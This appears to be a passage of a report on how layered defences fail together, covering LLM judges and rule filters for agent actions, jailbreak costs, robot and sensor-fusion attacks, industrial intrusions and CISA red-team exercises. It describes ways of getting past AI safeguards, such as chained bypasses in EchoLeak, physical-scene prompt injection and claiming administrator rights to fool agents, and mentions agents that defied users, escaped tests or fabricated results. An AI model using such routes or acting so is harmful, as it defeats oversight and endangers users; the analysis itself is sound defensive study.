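The rule layer had also been tested largely on actions that had helped shape its rules. One collection had been used to tune the rules, and in another the developers had added rules when they found actions that the layer missed. The layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each. In a third collection, which covered areas that the default rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). Even if such a layer failed independently of a judge, it would let through about half of the dangerous actions that the judge missed in areas like these.

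Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky commands that another team had collected. The rule layer missed 431 of them, and the three judges in that test missed between 336 and 407. Under the strict count, the rule-and-judge pairs were about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The near-independence in the main test may depend partly on having rules that suit the actions.

As in the jailbreak study, shared difficulty accounts for some of the overlap between judges, but Yang could not say how much. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers the study used to measure difficulty and how it counted referrals.

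#### A better layer can add nothing

A layer's performance alone was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted the missed actions that one more layer would catch. Over the four groups, the rule layer caught 86 under the strict count and a fourth judge caught 22. An extra set of rules for cloud systems then lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught none of the actions that the groups of judges had missed.

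By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns caught 9 dangerous actions that a group of judges had let through, even though the list missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. The gain is small, but a buyer comparing miss rates would have expected the improved rules to add more than the crude list.

The results also depend on whether referrals to a human count as catches. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its overall miss rate was 1.4% if someone always reviews referrals and decides correctly, and 9.8% if nobody does. When referrals counted as catches, the rule layer's advantage over a fourth judge shrank to 31 catches against 21.

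The model used as a judge can change during a test. Yang requested one model for 112 batches of actions, but the provider used an older version for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the change was visible only in a log field. If a company's provider does the same, the company's measurements of how two judges overlap may apply to a pair it no longer runs.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using judges from different companies did little to reduce their overlap in Yang's test. A judge from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek together counted as 1.26 layers under the strict count, which is within the range for judges from a single vendor.

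*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

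When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared a base model. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. A company that used both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

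These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas the joint miss rate depends on how often both fail. Another test by Kim and colleagues, in which one model marked the answers of others, is the closest parallel to a judge missing an attack. The judges systematically overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it has made the same mistake.

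Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure builds on an older formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the older version, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, a similarity of 0.5 is the same as a correlation of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for how confident each model is.

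They then had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Such a judge could be too lenient towards an agent built on a similar model, even if the two have different names and owners.

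Kim and colleagues' result for accurate models supports the trend that Goel and colleagues found, but Nogueira and colleagues' data on generated code contradict it. Both 2025 comparisons, however, predate the current generation of models.

A more recent test suggests that models' errors are still correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

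All 15 models were wrong together on 1.6% of questions. This is the relevant figure for layers that can each block an attack, since only one of them has to be right. It is much lower than the best model's 9.5%, but still far from what independence would give. If 15 independent models were each wrong half the time, all of them would be wrong on only about 3 questions in 100,000. A stack in which any one of 15 judges can block an action would also block every harmless action that any of them wrongly flags.

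Ghanem suggests why changing vendors does so little. Two models can share training data, a common ancestor, a training procedure, the software around them, a method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing vendors mainly changes the training procedure, while much of the data may be the same public text. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs from nine models, in which at least 62% were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors. A fixed rule or a mathematical proof works by a different method, so it may catch flaws that a model overlooks. Ghanem claims this advantage only for the kinds of fault that the rule or proof covers, and the rule layer had a 52.9% miss rate outside its own field.

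### What a determined attacker pays

Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and that someone who controls an action's text can also use it to mislead the judges. Published work on stronger attackers supports this warning. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite Nasr and colleagues among researchers who tailored attacks to specific defences and repeatedly broke them, even though the defences had looked robust against fixed sets of attacks. They also cite McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a whole pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. As in the warehouse example, breaking the layers one by one takes much less effort than finding a single input that beats them all.

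Layers may still be worth having if each success takes the attacker enough effort. The jailbreak study allows a rough estimate of that effort, because the researchers attacked Vicuna in two ways. In the search described above, a program recombined stock sentences around each request and tried about 720 candidate prompts per request. In the other attack, a second language model read Vicuna's replies and rewrote the request itself, trying only about 24 candidates per request. Dividing the number of candidates per request by the success rate gives the average number of prompts the attacker tries for each success.

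| Layer around Vicuna | Recombining attack: success rate | Prompts tried per success | Rewriting attack: success rate | Prompts tried per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 970 | 22% | 110 |
| Guard model | 3% | 24,000 | 19% | 120 |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 960 | 7% | 330 |
| Perturbation layer | 65% | 1,110 | 19% | 130 |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 1,000 | 24% | 100 |

The guard model made the recombining attack need about 25 times as many attempts per success. It made the rewriting attack need only about 15% more (58 successes in 300 attempts, compared with 67 without it), because the rewritten requests looked harmless. An attacker free to choose would use the rewriting attack, so the guard model's excellent result against recombining would not help much. The estimate is rough and may slightly understate the protection the layers provide, because each search against a layer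 started from prompts already prepared against the unprotected model and so had more time to succeed. Each candidate in the rewriting attack also takes more computation to produce, since a language model has to write it.

The priming prompt did the reverse, cutting the success of the rewriting attack from 22% to 7% but having no effect on the recombining attack. The two layers might therefore cover each other's weaknesses, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack the two layers together, and an attacker who faced both could look for a method that neither handles well.

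The seven-layer stack around Llama-2 was the only configuration in the study that was never beaten. All 300 attempts against it failed, while 14.7% of attempts against the unprotected model succeeded. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 300 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. They were three runs over the same 100 requests, so the uncertainty is larger, and a longer search might have succeeded. The stack also refused all 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones and all 400 harmless requests in a separate set. Llama-2 without any layers already refused 50% of the first set and 88% of the second.

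## What changes when the physical environment is one of the surfaces?

Unlike a chatbot, which only gives a bad answer when it misunderstands a request, a robot that misunderstands a room moves and changes what its sensors pick up next. Each check on the robot therefore depends on earlier observations, and an attacker can tamper with those observations without touching a computer.

### From a camera image to a moving robot

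Liu and colleagues describe an embodied agent as a closed loop. In the warehouse, the loop would run as follows:

1. Observation: cameras and scanners record an aisle, and the agent receives its task and anything it has kept in memory.
2. World state: software turns the recordings into facts, such as the robot's position and which aisles are empty.
3. Reasoning: the model works out what those facts mean for the task.
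4. Plan: the model chooses a route and an order of steps.
5. Action: the plan becomes a command that a machine can carry out, such as a speed or a turn.
6. Changed environment: the robot moves, the scene in front of it changes, and the cameras make a new observation.

Suppose a camera misses a person crouching behind a pallet in aisle 7. The world state then lists the aisle as empty, the model picks it as the shortest route, and the plan sends the robot through at full speed. The judge, which allows full speed only in empty aisles, approves the plan. A second program compares the commanded speed with the limit for aisle 7 and approves it too. Both checks work correctly, but they rely on the same incorrect world state. Only the robot's own scanner, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, can still reveal the error.

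Some robots produce even less for a checker to inspect. A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions directly into movements, often without writing down a plan or a list of facts. Liu and colleagues point out that the movement may then be the only place where a separate program can enforce a limit.

The loop also lets small errors add up. If a check allows a robot to stray 2 centimetres from its path at each step, an attacker can shift it by 1 centimetre each time without failing the check. After 50 shifts in the same direction, the robot is half a metre off course. Liu and colleagues cite an attack of this kind, called SilentDrift, which its developers tested in simulation.

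A robot gets many chances to notice a person, but repeated observation helps the defender less than it would if the misses were independent. Consecutive images show the same scene from nearly the same place, so whatever hid the person in the first image will probably hide them in the next. If the misses were independent, a camera that missed someone in 90% of images would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing them in 50 images in a row.

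The later stages stop some attacks. A misled model may direct the robot to something it can't reach, or a collision limit may stop the robot. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately how often an attack changes the plan and how often it produces the physical result the attacker wanted. If 60 of 100 attacks change the plan but only 15 achieve their aim, counting changed plans overstates the danger by a factor of four. Some of the other 45 may have failed only because the robot's arm was too short, so the company should not credit its defences with stopping all of them.

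### Where researchers have looked

Liu and colleagues' survey divides an embodied agent into five levels with twelve attack surfaces. They call the levels "layers", but these are parts of the system rather than defences. The counts below cover the 58 attack records and 61 defence records they had collected by August 2026. A record can appear in several rows.

| Level | Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
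|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Models, training data and suppliers | 16 | 12 |
| Incoming information | User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Incoming information | Memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |
| Incoming information | Signs, screens and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Incoming information | Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Incoming information | World state | 4 | 8 |
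| Decisions | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Decisions | Task plans | 17 | 22 |
| Decisions | Actions and tool commands | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure | Networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | Other agents and robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution | Movement and stopping | 5 | 18 |

Attack research concentrates on the model's image inputs and command outputs, while defence research concentrates on the commands and the machinery. A last check makes sense there, because a program can block a dangerous speed regardless of why the model chose it. But such a program may not detect a planted false memory that will cause trouble a week later.

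The rows with the fewest entries are memory, networks and communication between robots. The counts measure research attention, not how often attacks happen, and researchers favour images and movements partly because they are easy to test in large numbers. Networks appear in only six attack records, yet all three of the industrial attacks described below depended on them. Those plants did not run on language models, so the attacks can't show how future attackers will reach robots, but they are a reason not to assume that a rarely studied surface is safe.

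Most of the evidence also comes from simulation. Fewer than a third of the 58 attack records list a test on a real robot. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why simulated results may not carry over. Simulators often assume well-calibrated sensors, fixed delays and simple contact between objects, while a real robot has worn parts and late messages. Simulators can also reset the scene after a crash, which doesn't show how a robot would recover from a broken arm. These differences could make an attack harder or easier on a real machine.

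Liu and colleagues recommend recording the whole chain of an attack that passes through several parts of an agent. In one of their examples, text in the scene passes through perception into the plan, then into a command and finally into a physical effect. Another is the tampered model described earlier, which misbehaves when it detects a particular object. If such a record showed the warehouse judge that a change of route came from a poster and not from a dispatcher, the judge would have grounds to refuse a plan that otherwise looks ordinary.

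### Model flaws, machine flaws or something else?

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that a company would miss an important class of robot failures if it simply combined two existing disciplines, with one team protecting the language model and another protecting the machine. In these failures, each part works correctly but the parts don't fit together.

They describe three parts. The first interprets the instruction and chooses a goal, the second finds an efficient route to it, and the third keeps the machine stable along the route. Each has its own measure of success, and information is lost between them. Suppose a dispatcher tells the warehouse agent to fetch a drum of solvent quickly but to take care near the loading bay. The model interprets the request correctly but passes on only a destination and a deadline. The route planner finds the fastest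 path, which crosses the loading bay, and the controller follows it smoothly. Each part has succeeded by its own measure, but the request for care was lost at the first handover and the later parts cannot recover it.

Ma and colleagues give four reasons why such failures occur:

- A plan can make sense in words and still break a physical limit, such as how fast a gripper can lift a glass without dropping it.
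- The same action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Pushing a box to the edge of a table is harmless until someone sits beneath it.
- Small errors grow as they pass around the loop.
- Steps that are each safe can add up to something unsafe.

A controller with a mathematical guarantee may keep a robot within its limits while the robot carries out a harmful goal, because the guarantee covers only how the robot moves.

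Feng and colleagues likewise conclude that the safety of embodied AI is more than the safety of language agents plus the safety of robots. They trace failures that begin in sensors, communication software and training data and end in physical harm. They also stress that an accident can follow the same path as an attack. Fog, a dirty lens and a hostile laser can all put a false object into the world state, and the robot may then brake in the same way. Work on accidental faults can therefore also reveal routes that an attacker could use, but not how often an attacker would use them.

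Some experiments cited by Feng and colleagues show why testing parts separately can mislead. In one line of work, attackers made a driving system's planner fail while its perception still scored well on the usual measures. In another study, researchers hid malicious behaviour in a model that controlled a robot. The behaviour survived translation into robot instructions and triggered physical actions when it was written as correctly structured commands, but not reliably when it was written in ordinary language. This second result is partly good news, because a strict format between two parts can stop an attack by accident.

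Liu and colleagues also reject the idea that embodied security is simply the sum of existing fields, so three surveys from 2026 agree on this point. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent surveys would be, because Yue Zhang of Shandong University co-wrote the other two and all three teams draw on much of the same literature. None of the teams shows what share of real failures would remain if both the model and the machine were sound.

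Safety engineers have long studied accidents in which no component fails, and Feng and colleagues mention one method for doing so, STAMP, as part of the older tradition of industrial safety. Language models make the problem harder because they generate new goals and sequences of steps while the robot is running. A designer can list the states of a conveyor belt, but not every task someone might give a robot in words.

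### One object that two senses missed

Makers of self-driving cars rely heavily on redundancy across different types of sensor. A camera records colour and texture, and a LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Sensor fusion combines the two. Its protection against attack depends on the assumption that an attacker can't fool every sensor at once, so at least one accurate sensor remains to correct the others.

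Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. A sticker can mislead a camera but hardly changes the laser reflections, and laser attacks had so far worked only against LiDAR. Combining the two would cost more and require exact timing. Instead, they altered an object's shape, which affects both sensors. Slightly deforming a traffic cone changed both its camera image and its laser reflections, so that the software overlooked it. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the car's perception software.

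They tested the idea in four settings, only two of which used physical equipment:

| Setting | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving data, with the object added digitally | Three types of object, each in 100 real road scenes | More than 91% success |
| Real LiDAR on a real vehicle | 108 laser frames of a 3D-printed object | LiDAR detection missed it in 107 |
| Miniature physical scene | Camera and LiDAR together, at 20 positions | Both missed it 85–90% of the time |
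| Driving simulator | 100 runs towards the deformed cone | A crash in every run, against none with a normal cone |

The complete failure, from sensing to collision, occurred only in the simulator. The 108 laser frames show the same printed object, so they are much weaker evidence than 108 separate trials. Cao and colleagues attacked only the combination of camera and LiDAR. A car might also have a separate radar-based emergency brake, though they cite a study in which such brakes failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

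This is still a clear case of correlated failure, and it needed only one entry point. The two sensors use different physics, but both depend on the object's shape, and software trained on examples interpreted both signals. Full knowledge of the target helped but was not always essential, since an object designed against one fusion program also worked against others about 75% of the time.

Five years later, researchers still know much less about attacks on sensor fusion than about attacks on single sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars and found that only a few examined fusion. One of these used objects that interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. Another kept false LiDAR data consistent with the camera image. A camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance, so a false LiDAR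 object placed along the right line of sight can agree with a real image.

Khan and colleagues also describe a vulnerability in the program that combines the signals. Some systems process each sensor's data separately and then match the detected objects, for instance by how much their outlines overlap. The matching program is a shared dependency, and an attacker who understands its rules can target the matching itself. Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR signals, which made the system accept nonexistent objects with high confidence. They ran this test only in simulation, and they list the shortage of real-world tests among the field's main weaknesses.

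They conclude that attackers exploit the redundancy that was meant to ensure safety. That is true of these attacks, but a second type of sensor still defeats many simpler ones. Someone with a printed sticker can no longer hide an obstacle from a car that has LiDAR as well as cameras. The attacker has to do more work, either to find a property that both sensors depend on or to attack both at once.

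### Text that a model takes as an order

Sensors can also deliver an attack while working correctly. If someone tapes a notice with instructions on it to a wall, the camera may capture every word accurately and the model may then follow the instructions. This is prompt injection through the physical scene. Liu and colleagues separate it from sensor tampering because the two need different defences. A second camera, for example, would not stop the injection, because it would capture the same notice.

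Several studies test this weakness under different conditions. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) used a real robot controlled by a vision-language model. *CHAI* (2025) combined simulation with physical scenes. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) used simulation to study hostile text and objects in a robot's surroundings. Together, these studies show that the failure can occur outside a simulator, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

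A filter for malicious language is a poor defence against commands written on walls. "Use aisle 7" is a harmless sentence, and it would be a proper command from a dispatcher. The agent needs to know whether the writer has authority to give orders, and a sentence on a wall carries no evidence of that.

The same confusion can reach physical devices through an office program. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the owner asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation and later operated real devices in the owner's home, including lights, a boiler and a window. The devices accepted the commands because they came from an assistant that was allowed to give them. The attacker did not need access to the home network, because the same assistant could read messages from strangers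 and control the house. Google added further protections after the researchers reported the problem.

Attackers can also cause harm by triggering a safety response. Liu and colleagues cite two examples. In *FreezeVLA* (2025), altered images made a simulated robot stop acting. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (2026), safety-related messages made robots halt or refuse repeatedly, both in simulation and on real equipment. A needless stop in a warehouse wastes time, but Cao and colleagues note that a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind. Whether a layer that triggers a stop has worked therefore depends on whether stopping is safe.

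### Three attacks on industrial sites

Large industrial plants usually have two sets of controllers. One runs the process, and a separate safety system shuts it down if a pressure or temperature passes a limit. In 2017 attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, later named Triton, that targeted the safety system. If Triton had disabled that system, a later fault or attack on the process could have continued without an automatic shutdown.

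Several layers failed before that point. The attackers had crossed the boundaries between networks and reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The last layer, inside the controllers, held. The controllers compared the programs running on their redundant processors, found a mismatch and shut the plant down safely, which led investigators to the malware. The attackers may have made a mistake, and a more careful version of the malware might not have triggered the check. The process controls and the safety system ran on separate machines, but an intruder could reach both over connected networks.

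In December 2015, intruders at three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine used stolen credentials to operate the companies' own control systems and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also tried to slow recovery by flooding a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage, switching off backup power in control centres, and damaging the software of devices that relayed commands to substations.

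The backup power could be switched off over the network, so it shared a weakness with the systems it was supposed to keep running, even though it looks like a separate resource from the grid controls, the telephones and the substation links. The telephones were a second surface that the attackers could reach from outside. Manual control still worked. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within hours. Manual control shared little with the other layers because the equipment still had handles and the companies still had people who knew how to use them, both of which a more automated grid might lack.

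On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that the aim was purely destructive. The farms used the same make of device for remote access, and it accepted logins without a second proof of identity. Some of the industrial equipment behind it still had default passwords. The attackers damaged controllers, and grid operators lost their remote connection to the farms.

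Although the farms lost their network defences, they kept generating electricity because the turbines and panels did not need that connection to run. At the heating plant, one defensive layer, the security software on the computers, detected the attack and blocked a program designed to erase their data, and customers kept their heat. The common access device also shows how an ordinary purchasing decision can create the correlation between sites that matters to insurers.

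In all three cases the attackers caused or threatened physical effects without going near the equipment. None of the attackers combined an on-site break-in with a network intrusion. We also can't tell from three well-known incidents how often layers stop an attack, because attacks that fail early seldom become famous.

### Planning for both kinds of attack together

Nuclear regulators plan for combined cyber and physical attacks, which security specialists call blended attacks. They begin with a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to resist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version for sabotage lists a cyber attack alongside armed assault, insiders and vehicle bombs. The IAEA also recommends that operators protect the computers used for physical protection, nuclear safety and material accounting against the attackers described in the design basis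 threat.

Planning for physical and network attacks together matters because guards have to reach intruders in time. Fences, doors and walls delay intruders, but this delay helps only after someone detects them. Suppose an alarm on the outer fence gives guards 10 minutes before intruders could reach a vital area, and the guards need 6, which leaves 4 to spare. If a network intruder silences that alarm, the first warning may come from an inner door, with only 4 minutes of barriers left behind it. The guards then arrive 2 minutes late, even though the barriers are as strong as before.

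Planners could miss the problem by testing the barriers and the network separately, because the barriers would pass and one failed alarm might be recorded as a minor network fault. They can find it by including both in one scenario and tracking when each event happens. They can then ask which alarms and communications the guards rely on, and whether one intrusion could disable them all. Sites keep the details of their threat assessments secret, so outsiders cannot easily check which combinations they have tested or how well the guards performed.

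## Have layered defences held in real intrusions and red-team exercises?

Laboratory tests can run the same attacks against every layer, but real intrusions better show how layers fail together in practice, because they involve defences that people have installed, left half-configured and sometimes forgotten. Real intrusions are a poor guide to how often this happens, because companies usually have to disclose the loss of customer data but have little reason to report an attack they blocked.

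Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on firms like the warehouse company, and 20 succeed. If half of the successes become public but only 1 in 200 of the failures does, the public record will contain 10 breaches and about 5 blocked attacks. A reader would conclude that the defences failed two times in three, when they failed one time in fifty. Unnoticed intrusions cause an error in the other direction, because they never enter the record.

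Reports about AI agents have the same problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the AI evaluation research organisation METR has collected 44 cases in which large companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test or fabricated results. These cases can't give a miss rate without a matching count of the runs in which the barriers held. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, which would at least make the list more complete.

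### A federal agency that missed its own alarms

Red-team exercises avoid part of this problem, because the attackers also record what failed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published detailed accounts of two such exercises in 2024. It presented the first, an attack on a large federal agency, as evidence that defence in depth is necessary (CISA, 2024).

That exercise took about eight months of 2023, and for the first five the agency's security team had no official notice of it. The agency had firewalls, an identity management system, and endpoint detection, which is software on each computer that looks for signs of attack. CISA's team entered through two surfaces, exploiting a web server that the agency had left unpatched for three months and separately tricking an employee into opening a malicious file. It took over the whole Windows network, reached the agency's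 most sensitive servers and crossed into a partner organisation. CISA says the defenders did not detect the team during those first five months.

Some of the layers worked better than that result suggests. The endpoint software detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing file, but agency staff did not always read the alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network traffic without the security team knowing. A test of the endpoint software alone would have counted its detections as successes. In practice, the software and the people who should have responded to it formed a single layer, which failed because those people did not respond.

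Other layers failed because they depended on something the intruders already had:

- The identity system blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, but some privileged accounts had never been enrolled in it. A former employee had left the passwords for two of them in an unprotected file, and nobody had changed those passwords for more than eight years.
- Any compromised computer held a readable copy of the detection rules, including the folders that the rules ignored. Breaking into one machine therefore gave the team a guide to avoiding detection on the others.
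- Investigators collected evidence on the compromised machines themselves, where the team could watch them do it. They also trusted file dates that the team had altered, and discussed the investigation through accounts on the compromised network.

The second and third of these are cascades in the sense used earlier, because the loss of one computer weakened the layers that should have detected that loss, without anyone having to tamper with the detection software.

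The defenders' rules also shared a weakness against unfamiliar tools. The team used more than half a dozen programs to control the machines it had taken over. When the defenders found one, they wrote a rule that caught several similar files but none from the other six families of tools. More rules of that kind would have improved detection of familiar attacks but done little against new ones. A further layer was missing because nobody monitored a common route for hidden outgoing messages. The staff believed that their parent organisation was doing so.

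The web server belonged to a group of machines running Solaris, an operating system unrelated to Windows. The team controlled that whole group for months but could not move into the Windows network because it had no valid Windows credentials. The network itself did little to keep the two apart. After phishing gave it a second way in, the team showed that it could move between them without detection. An attacker with only the web server as a way in might still have reached the Windows network eventually, since CISA later found weak passwords on several Windows accounts, but the attack would have taken longer and been easier to detect.

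### A layer the attackers did not know about

The second exercise, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, took about three months and targeted an unnamed organisation that runs critical infrastructure. The red team sent phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but neither gave the team access. The organisation had two endpoint security products on its workstations, and outsiders could find out about only one. The other blocked the files, which the team had not tested against it.

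The team had researched the organisation's defences before choosing its tools, and the only layer that held was the one it had not discovered. This is rare evidence of how much an adaptive attacker gains from knowing the defences. It is a single case, however, and the organisation would probably have lost its advantage in a second attempt by a team that knew about both products. Staff also failed to read the alert generated by the successful block, so it gave the organisation no warning.

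The team then found another way in, through an old web server with a known flaw. The organisation's security staff had reported the flaw, and managers had accepted the risk. Someone in a programme that invites outsiders to find and report flaws had then exploited it, probably leaving behind the back door that CISA's team later used. To compensate for the flaw, the organisation had installed a firewall designed for websites, but had configured it only to monitor traffic. An auditor's diagram would have shown the firewall as a layer of defence, although it could not block an attack.

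Once inside, the team found a strong common cause of failure in a shared folder that held the personal files of hundreds of Linux users. Because of one insecure setting, anyone with full control of a single connected machine could read all the files. The team collected 61 private keys, including keys for two accounts with complete control of hundreds of servers. Every server that accepted those keys had its own login check, but each check worked correctly and let the team in because the keys were valid.

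The defenders did better here than at the federal agency. After CISA told the organisation about the flaw, they began hunting for intruders and cut the team's access back to four machines. They found one of the team's most useful positions because a powerful key was being used to log in at odd hours and for unusual lengths of time. This method compared activity with what was normal for that key, so it did not depend on recognising the team's tools. The exercise coordinators eventually had the defenders stop blocking the team so that the test could continue. The result is hard to score because CISA's warning helped the defenders and the halt to blocking helped the team, and neither would have happened in a real attack.

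Two other defences held. CISA's team could not crack the password of any of the 115 service accounts it targeted, and it found no route to the network containing the industrial devices. It did reach a screen that staff use to monitor those devices, and it could have altered data that came from them. The separation withstood three months of effort, but the team had little time left when it reached the screen, so the separation may not have been complete.

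CISA's team ended by staging 13 events intended to provoke a response. CISA identified no response when a stolen administrator account ran programs on other machines, or when a central server contacted an outside computer. In several other cases, software reversed a change or removed a file without any sign that a person had noticed. A proxy probably blocked the team's first attempt to send out a gigabyte of mock data, but the team succeeded on the second by sending it in smaller pieces. Somebody had switched off an alert for new top-level administrators, but it worked when staff turned it on and the team repeated the test. Unlike case reports, the exercise gives a count of attempts, but dividing the misses by 13 would not give a reliable miss rate because CISA could not see all of the organisation's responses. Most of the events also tested whether anyone noticed, rather than whether several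 layers failed together.

### One key for many mailboxes

In 2023 a group associated with China broke into the Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the official US investigation.

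The intruders had a key that Microsoft used to sign authentication tokens, the digital passes a service issues after someone logs in. Anyone who could forge a token could skip both the password check and the second proof of identity. Adding login layers to an account made no difference, because they all ended in a token that the same key could produce.

Two other protections, an expiry date and a boundary between types of customer, should have kept the theft of one key from becoming a breach of many organisations, but both had already failed unnoticed. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and had not yet automated the process. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens allowed it to open business and government mail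 as well. Microsoft could not tell the board how the intruders had obtained the key.

*US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes the board as calling the intrusion preventable and blaming a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. The board uses "cascade" more loosely than this report does, since the failure to retire the key did not cause the flaw in the token check. They were separate mistakes that one attack could exploit together.

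The US State Department, one of the victims, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written a rule to flag unusual mailbox access, using detailed logs that Microsoft then supplied only with a more expensive licence. A forged token passed every check that relied on the key. The rule still caught the intruders because it examined what happened to the mail after login, and they read it differently from its owners. Customers without those logs had no equivalent layer.

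### What claims data can add

Insurers' data, unlike incident reports, includes firms that did not suffer a loss. Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour reviewed studies based on such data, along with other measurements, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* They found the strongest evidence for reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet, followed by prompt patching. Requiring a second proof of identity protected individual accounts well, but firms that applied it inconsistently lost much of the benefit. How a firm implemented a control seemed to matter more than whether it had adopted it, which fits the example of the firewall in monitoring mode.

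The review ranks individual measures but does not estimate how often two of them fail in the same intrusion. Insurance claims data could in principle help estimate this. Suppose 4% of firms with neither of two controls make a claim each year, and either control alone halves that to 2%. If the controls failed independently, 1% of firms with both should make a claim. A rate of 1.8% would suggest that the two controls mostly stop the same attacks.

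Even then, differences between firms could distort the comparison. Firms that buy both controls may also patch faster and train their staff better, which would make the controls look more independent than they are. They may also be richer and attract more attacks, which would have the opposite effect. The rate would still be calculated per firm rather than per attack, so a firm that blocked 500 attempts would look the same as one that nobody had attacked. An insurer would need to know which controls each attack had met, and firms seldom keep that information for failed attacks.

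### AI assistants that read strangers' words

The flaw in a Microsoft office assistant mentioned earlier, in which a crafted email could expose private data without a click, became known as EchoLeak. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. The assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had several protections, and Aim's researchers found a gap in each:

- A classifier looked for prompt injection, but missed instructions worded as if for a human reader.
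- A filter removed outside links from the assistant's answers, but did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- The browser loaded content only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could pass a request on to an outside address.

These protections failed in sequence because someone had searched for a weakness in each and combined the bypasses that worked. Layers protect least when an attacker can practise against them, and a researcher with an ordinary subscription could do so on their own account. The layers had no component or bug in common, but they all faced the same problem. An earlier design decision let the assistant read a stranger's email together with the user's private files, and every later filter had to compensate for that. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, so the case shows that a complete attack path existed but not that criminals had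 found it.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes similar weaknesses, which the company's internal red team found during six months of testing agents that can run programs and use company data. The most common defence was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging inputs or outputs. The team treats these layers as sharing one weakness, because language models enforce both and a plausible story can mislead either. Testers often succeeded by telling an agent that they were debugging it or had administrator rights. Judge models also tended to approve routine development tasks such as installing software, which an attacker can use to run any program.

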